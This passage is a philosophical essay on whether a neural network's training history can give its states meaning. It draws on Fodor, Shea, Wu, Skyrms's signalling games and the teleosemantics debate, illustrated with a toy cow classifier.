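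Accounts that base meaning on structure may count too many things as meaningful. Somewhere in the universe, gas particles will at some point spell out "1+1=2" by chance. Demski thinks that anyone who counts Swampman's thoughts as meaningful because of their structure should count the gas as meaningful too. A commenter on *Teleosemantics & Swampman* disagrees, because Swampman has mechanisms that produce internal states and others that use them, while the gas has neither. This seems a good reason to treat them differently. But the commenter concedes that without a history, many different mechanisms might fit equally well as the user of a state, and it is unclear which one fixes the state's content.

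Structural optimisation also fails to make S mean "cow". If we suppose the classifier was optimised to find cows anywhere, we would predict a weight of 1 from C and 0 from G. The actual weights, 0.5 and 0.5, fit better if we suppose it was optimised to match the targets on the 1,000 pictures.

If training history fixes meaning, then when the trained classifier and its chance duplicate give the same value of S for the same empty meadow, only the trained one can be making a mistake. Yet an engineer would repair both in the same way. Defenders of the history view can reply that content helps explain how the trained classifier got its weights, whereas the duplicate got its weights by chance. But content would then explain nothing about what the two machines do from now on that their weights don't already explain.

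Those who reject training history as a basis for meaning have to explain malfunction without it. Suppose chance produces a classifier whose output S has a weight of 0.5 from G (grass) and −0.5 from C (cow). S is above zero for an empty meadow, zero for a cow on grass, and below zero for a cow on sand. The classifier's present structure fits two descriptions equally: a cow classifier with one sign wrong, or a perfect detector of grass without cows. If a trained network had the same weights, its training records could at least show whether the minus sign came from training or from a later memory fault.

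## Whether training can be described without semantic notions

If training is to explain what S means, the description of training must not already rely on meaning. Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, adds that a naturalistic theory may use only things that some science recognises, such as causes, laws or functions. People often describe training by saying that a network learns the concept of a cow, that its answers are correct, and that its labels come from people who know what cows are. These terms are harmless if they are shorthand for descriptions that don't rely on meaning, but the circularity objection is that some of them aren't.

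### Learning a concept by testing guesses

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that nobody can learn a genuinely new concept. The blog post *Fodor on concepts* (2013) explains his reasoning with a made-up word, "miv". A learner looks at cards, some of which are miv, and gets a cookie for identifying them correctly and a bolt of lightning for failing. The argument runs as follows:

1. She can learn what "miv" means only by making guesses and testing them against the cookies and the lightning.
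2. A guess has the form "a card is miv if it has such-and-such a property", for example "if it shows a cow".
3. To make that guess, she must already be able to think of something as a cow.
4. The cookies can therefore teach her that "miv" means "cow", but they can't give her the concept of a cow.

Fodor concluded that most of the concepts we express with single words are innate. *End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) points out that these would include "carburetor", "floss", the concepts expressed by nearly all of the more than 1.4 million entries in the English Wiktionary, and the concepts of inventions nobody has made yet. Only obvious combinations such as "purple accordion" might be learnable, and in 2008 Fodor argued that even those are not.

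Many philosophers think one of the premises must be false. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, argues that it is possible to learn concepts by testing hypotheses without circularity. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, answer the 2008 version of the argument, in which people acquire concepts by purely biological processes. For a network, step 1 is the obvious weak point, because gradient descent starts only with some numbers for the weights, not with a guess about cows.

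A defender of Fodor could reply that the wiring amounts to a stock of guesses, because the builders settle before training that S will be some weighted sum of C and G. This reply has some force for the cow classifier, because C responds to cow outlines from the start, and S only combines it with G, much as "purple accordion" combines two older concepts. But in a network that builds its own detectors, the wiring only limits what training can produce. It doesn't represent the possible results, just as a lock with three dials and 1,000 possible settings doesn't represent the 999 it isn't set to.

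### New representations without reasoning

In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea finds a deeper assumption behind Fodor's argument, that if a psychological process produces a new representation, the change must make sense in light of what the earlier states represented, as drawing a conclusion from evidence does. Shea argues that some networks are counterexamples. Their training turns states that merely carry information into states that represent, and we can explain how without mentioning what any state represents.

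Some of his examples have no targets. In a competitive network, each unit stores a list of numbers, and the list closest to the input moves toward it. Suppose two such units, P and Q, receive the activations of C and G. P starts with the numbers 0.6 and 0.5, and Q with 0.5 and 0.4. A cow on grass gives 1 and 1, which is closer to P's numbers, so P moves a tenth of the way, to 0.64 and 0.55. A kitchen gives 0 and 0, which is closer to Q's, so Q moves to 0.45 and 0.36. After many more images, P is near 1 and 1 while Q is near 0 and 0, and the two units have sorted the pictures into those with a cow on grass and those with neither. The pictures had no labels, and the rule uses only distances between numbers.

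Shea also discusses NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn English text into phonemes, the sounds of speech. Before training, the activations in its hidden layer showed no relevant grouping, but afterwards they fell into one group for vowels and another for consonants. Shea applies two theories of content: Fodor's asymmetric dependence, and his own "infotel semantics", a form of teleosemantics in which a state means the condition whose correlation with it explains why training made the system behave as it does. On both theories, the hidden layer represents vowels after training but not before. The input already represented strings of letters, but these representations only helped cause the new one, and the network did not define a vowel as a complicated property of letters.

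One might object that this is no more learning than acquiring a concept from a bump on the head is. Shea answers that learning extracts information from the learner's surroundings. Within an hour of birth, babies prefer to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. According to one theory, this preference supplies faces to a second system, which comes to recognise a particular person, John, by picking up the features that different views of him share. This explains why a baby has to see John to learn to recognise him, whereas a bump on the head has no such connection with John. Similarly, a network's sensitivity to cows normally comes from pictures of cows.

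Shea's argument shows that a new representation need not result from reasoning with old ones. But the explanation of what the new state represents still involves people. On infotel semantics, NETtalk's output units represent phonemes because the modeller interpreted them that way and used that interpretation to compute the error. The hidden layer then represents vowels because distinguishing them from consonants helps the network produce the right phonemes.

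### Correct responses

The same worry applies to Dretske's 1981 account of the learning period. Suppose we define that period as the time in which a child comes to respond correctly to birds. By using the word "correctly", we assume that her response is supposed to be to birds, which is what the learning period was meant to explain.

We can define a network's learning period without semantic notions. The builders might end training when every output is within 0.5 of its target, which only requires comparing numbers. Or they could define the period as the steps at which the weights change. Fodor's complaint that any such boundary is arbitrary still applies, but an arbitrary boundary doesn't make the account circular.

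In 1983 and 1987, the philosopher Barry Loewer raised a related difficulty, which, according to *Information and Content*, concerns how to interpret the probabilities in Dretske's definition of information. If a probability measures someone's confidence, then information requires a believer. So Dretske needs objective probabilities, and for the training images these can be proportions. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* cites a 1997 work by Loewer, among others, for the view that nobody has yet explained representation in naturalistic terms. One reason it gives is that existing theories presuppose the content they try to explain.

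### Renaming the cows

It is easier to see whether labels bring meaning into training if we write the update as arithmetic. For the classifier with the squared loss, the rule is

new weight = old weight − r(s − t)a

where r is the step size, s is the output, t is the target and a is the activation of the detector. The label file contains the word "cow" for 500 images, and a line of the program turns that word into t = 1. Suppose someone replaces "cow" with "horse" in both places before training starts. The first cow image still raises both weights from 0.2 to 0.26, and every later change is the same too, so the finished network has exactly the same weights.

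The same is true of text. If we swap the tokens "cow" and "horse" throughout a language model's training texts, and swap the numbers that the model initially assigns to them, training produces the same model with the entries for the two tokens exchanged. A word's meaning affects training only through the pictures people apply the word to and the passages they use it in.

The renaming argument answers the simplest form of the charge, since the "error" is only s − t and the "label" is only t. But it also creates a problem for anyone who wants training to fix content. The same numbers could have come from a factory where C records a machine's vibration, G its heat, and t whether it broke down. If we describe training only as arithmetic, we leave out the cows as well as the meanings, so we can't explain why S is about cows. To explain that, we have to say where the numbers came from.

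The labels used to train S came from a person who recognised cows. This alone doesn't make S's content derived, because nobody has to go on interpreting S, just as nobody has to go on interpreting the pose that breeders selected in pointers. A child who learns about birds usually has a teacher who can already think about them, and the child's thoughts are still her own. But if every learner needed such a teacher, a theory based on teaching would explain how content spreads but not how it began.

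We can find out what the labeller's understanding contributes by replacing her with a microphone. Suppose the builders put it next to the camera and set t to 1 whenever it picks up a loud, low sound like a moo. If every cow moos and nothing else makes such a sound, t has the same value as before for every image, so the weights are the same. The builders chose the threshold with cows in mind, but nobody has to recognise a cow to set the target for a particular image.

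If the correlation with cows is enough to make S mean "cow", then S means "cow" in this case too. But S might also mean "something is mooing", and nothing in the training rules that out. In the labeller's case, S might likewise mean "someone will type 'cow'", but we tend to dismiss that because we know she meant the animals. So her understanding isn't needed for the correlation, but it helps us choose between possible contents, and a theory that relies on it for that choice is circular again.

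In other kinds of training, the target depends less directly on people's understanding. In self-supervised training, the target is a part of the data that the network has not yet received, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video.

| Training | What supplies the target | Where someone's understanding enters |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures | A typed label | In producing each target |
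| Text prediction | The next token | In writing the text |
| Automatic checks | A program's verdict | In choosing the tests or rules |
| Video prediction | The next frame | In choosing where to point the camera |

Training on video prediction can leave people out almost entirely, because a camera left on a post would film passing cows even if nobody had ever thought about a cow. But the distality problem remains. The loss falls when the network's output matches the next frame, so the network's states may be about pixels instead of cows.

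### Wu's regress

Removing people from the data still leaves the question of how the network itself could begin to represent anything. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Yiling Wu argues that the main philosophical theories can't answer it, because they all start with a system that is already organised to represent. Wu distinguishes three things that people may call representation:

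- Natural information is a reliable correlation, such as the one between smoke and fire.
- A statistical encoding is a state that compresses regularities in data, as the activations of a trained network do. Learning can produce it in a system that represents nothing beforehand.
- A content-manipulable representation stands for something, and the system's later operations are sensitive to what it stands for instead of only to its position among other encodings. It can also misrepresent, and the failure must count as one within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgment.

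Complexity doesn't turn an encoding into a representation, so even an enormous network might have only encodings. A simple system might have representations if it used its states in the right way.

Wu then examines five traditions. Fodor's language of thought begins with mental symbols, and his argument about concept learning suggests that learning can't supply the first ones. Predictive processing holds that the brain uses a model of the world to predict its input. If we take that model to be a representation, the theory starts with expectations that are already about the world. Enactivism explains basic cognition through an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, without using representations, but it still has to explain how thought about absent or abstract things begins. Edmund Husserl's phenomenology starts with a consciousness already directed at things.

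Teleosemantics is the hardest case for Wu, who accepts that natural selection involves no meaning. Wu argues that selection can give a state content only if other parts of the system already use it as a guide, and this kind of use is part of what a theory of the first representations has to explain. If we explain the use by citing an earlier representation, we have to explain that one too, and so on. Calling the earlier representation innate only moves the question to evolution. We can end the regress with a purely physical description, but we still have to explain why the physical states represent anything.

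Every explanation leaves something unexplained, but Wu thinks these theories leave the wrong thing unexplained. Early geneticists could leave the gene unexplained because they were trying to explain inheritance, not genes. Explaining how representation begins by citing a system that already represents is more like explaining how the first replicator appeared by citing genetic replication. Wu therefore requires that a successful theory not presuppose representations in the system before it changes into a representing one, and that it make this change intelligible.

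Teleosemantics may require less to be in place before selection than Wu supposes. Artiga defines a sender and a receiver as two mechanisms connected so that the output of one is the input of the other. G and the output unit are connected in this way before training. If "using a state as a guide" means only that the state affects what happens next, it involves no representation. If it means treating the state as being about something, a teleosemanticist can say that selection produces this kind of use and doesn't require it beforehand. Wu's argument needs a third kind of use that is more than cause and effect but must exist before selection can fix content, and it isn't clear what that would be.

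The contrast between encodings and representations is also hard to maintain. A mechanism can respond to what a state is about only by responding to the state's physical form. The program that prints "cow" responds to the number S, and a neuron responds to the chemicals that reach it. As Shea points out, explanations of thought in terms of mental representations also assume that the representations cause one another because of their form. If sensitivity to content required more than this, brains would lack it too.

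Wu's requirement that an error count as a failure within the system's own organisation raises a similar problem. A frog that snaps at a pellet may have nothing inside it that registers a mistake. If that means the frog hasn't misrepresented anything, then Wu expects teleosemantics to explain something more demanding than the errors it was meant to explain. Wu denies this, saying that misrepresentation doesn't require sophisticated reasoning, but most teleosemantic theories don't even require a system to register its own mistakes.

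Wu suggests that a system with representations should still perform well when content and statistical patterns conflict. Wu illustrates this with studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models did worse on reasoning tasks that broke the usual associations between words. Developers have since replaced the models tested with much more capable ones. People also reason worse when a valid argument has a conclusion they find hard to believe, so poor performance on such tasks doesn't show that a system lacks content.

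### A game with two signals

Wu invites readers to look for a theory that meets both requirements. A good place to look is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969). Brian Skyrms later studied signalling games whose players follow simple rules of learning or evolution, and his *The flow of information in signaling games* shows that signals that carry no information at first can acquire it this way.

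In a simple version, the world is in state 1 half the time and in state 2 the other half. A sender reacts to the state by producing signal A or signal B. A receiver, which has no access to the state, reacts to the signal by performing act 1 or act 2. The round succeeds if the act has the same number as the state.

We can represent what the players have learned with urns of balls. The sender has one urn for each state, and each starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for act 1 and one for act 2. In each round, the sender draws from the urn for the current state, and the receiver draws from the urn for the signal sent. Both put their balls back, and if the round succeeded, each adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn.

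At the start, A is equally likely in both states, so it carries no information. Suppose that in the first round the state is 1, the sender draws A and the receiver draws act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now contains two A balls and one B ball, so

P(state 1 | A) = (1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 4/7

The information that A carries in favour of state 1 is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one:

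log₂ [(4/7) / (1/2)] ≈ 0.19 bits

A also makes state 2 less likely, so the information in A, averaged over the two states and weighted by their probabilities given A, is only about 0.015 bits. The receiver now responds to A with act 1 two times in three, and the next round has about a 51% chance of success, up from 50%. If the sender eventually always uses A in state 1 and B in state 2, both measures of the information in A reach 1 bit.

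In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms recalls claiming in 1996 that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty". His claim concerned evolution in games with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, where perfect signalling systems are the only evolutionarily stable strategies. In simple cases, almost every starting point leads to such a system. Which signal goes with which state depends on how the process starts, since the rules treat the signals alike.

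The reward rule needs no semantic notions, despite what the word "reward" may suggest. It just adds balls if the number of the state matches the number of the act. Neither player has to want anything or know what A means. A modeller chose the rule, as builders choose a loss, but in nature the corresponding fact could be that both animals eat when the act fits the state.

A signal can gain information without reward. If the players add balls after every round, whether or not it succeeds, the same first round leaves the sender's urns as they were in the rewarded case, and A again raises the probability of state 1 to 4/7. With reward, however, the link between A and state 1 grows and persists because act 1 succeeds in state 1, and A thereby acquires a selected function.

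We need that function to make sense of error. Suppose signalling has become perfect, and the sender then slips and produces A in state 2. Godfrey-Smith's *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* explains that, for Skyrms, a signal carries information by changing the probabilities of states of the world. On that view, occasional slips make A less informative but not false. In Artiga's teleosemantic version, A means the state that explains the receiver's past successes. That is state 1, so A is false when the state is 2.

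The game comes close to meeting Wu's two requirements. The receiver has a separate urn for each signal from the start, so signals already affect what it does. But at first it responds to A and B in the same way, so it can't be using them as guides to anything. The information a signal carries and the receiver's use of it then increase together in small steps, as a hidden unit and its outgoing connection do under backpropagation. The players don't register their mistakes, because failed rounds leave the urns unchanged. They would if the rule also removed balls after a failure. The game does not solve the disjunction problem. If state 1 is always a cow on grass, A might mean "cow" or "grass", or it might be an instruction to perform act 1.

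Another question is whether we can identify senders and receivers in a brain or a network without an interpreter. Godfrey-Smith points out that the same neuron's firing might count as a signal, as the reception of one, or as the sending of another, depending on how we divide up a large web of neurons. Artiga replies that neuroscientists use evidence to settle how brain mechanisms are organised. For example, they disagree about which of two areas involved in recognising faces sends signals to the other, and they have tested this by studying patients with damage to one of them. In a trained classifier, the wiring shows which way the signals go but not where the receiver ends. The receiver of S might be the rule that compares it with 0.5, or the whole program that prints "cow".

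### Can such states be true or false?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that selection can give states functions, but they deny that having a function is enough to make a state true or false. They call the task of explaining true and false content in naturalistic terms the Hard Problem of Content. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, set out Hutto and Myin's position and reply to it.

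According to Hutto and Myin, a state can depend reliably on some condition in the world, tend to produce a certain response, and exist because it does both. Yet its function may be only to guide the response, not to represent that "things stand thus and so". They think that content of this kind depends on social practices. The labeller takes part in such a practice when she types "cow", but on their view adjusting the classifier's weights would not by itself make S the kind of state that can be true or false.

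Mann and Pain agree that correlation alone isn't content, but they argue that Millikan's theory avoids the problem because it doesn't start from a natural correlation and then add a function. A tree's rings correlate with its age whether or not anything uses them. In the case of a honeybee's dance, evolution shaped the dancing and watching bees together. The dance is supposed to correspond to where the food is, and that correspondence makes it useful to the watchers. If there is no food at the place the dance indicates, the dance is false. A signal produced by accident can still be true if the world happens to match it. Whether a signal is true helps to explain why the receiver succeeds or fails, and Mann and Pain ask what else a truth condition would have to do.

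The philosopher John Haugeland suggested that one missing element might be a commitment to objects that behave consistently, so that one way of checking a property can correct another. He argued that real error requires this commitment. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. An unusual pattern of red and green stripes sets off the same response, although butterflies with that pattern are generally safe to eat. Since every healthy bird responds this way, Haugeland thought biology gives us no reason to say that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, only that their detection mechanism has a limitation.

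The classifier's high value for an empty meadow is similar, because every copy with the same weights produces that value. Mann and Pain reply that Haugeland's commitments might turn out to be functions. They may be right about people and some animals, but the cow classifier has no second way to check whether a cow is present.

Hutto and Myin also require a theory to explain how someone can think of the same thing in different ways. Suppose Fred reads that Mark Twain has died and feels only mild interest. Later the grocer tells him that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died, and Fred is upset. He doesn't know that Twain and Clemens are the same man. Many philosophers conclude that his two beliefs present the man differently, and that this difference is part of their content.

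Mann and Pain deny that a theory of content has to explain the case in that way. They use Millikan's account, in which Fred has two separate mental structures that stand for the same man. News about "Twain" activates one, while news about "Clemens" activates the other, which is connected to Fred's beliefs about his neighbour. The beliefs have different effects because they use different structures, even though both are true under the same conditions. Similarly, a network could have two hidden units that both represent cows, one responding to their shape and the other to their sound, with each feeding a different output.

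Mann and Pain worry that, without this requirement, the rest of the dispute may be only about words. Both sides agree that selection shaped the frog's visual system and tongue to work together, and that the signal between them sometimes occurs when there is no fly. Mann and Pain call the signal false in those cases. Hutto and Myin would say that it is directed at something in the world and has failed to do its job, but that it isn't the kind of thing that could be true.
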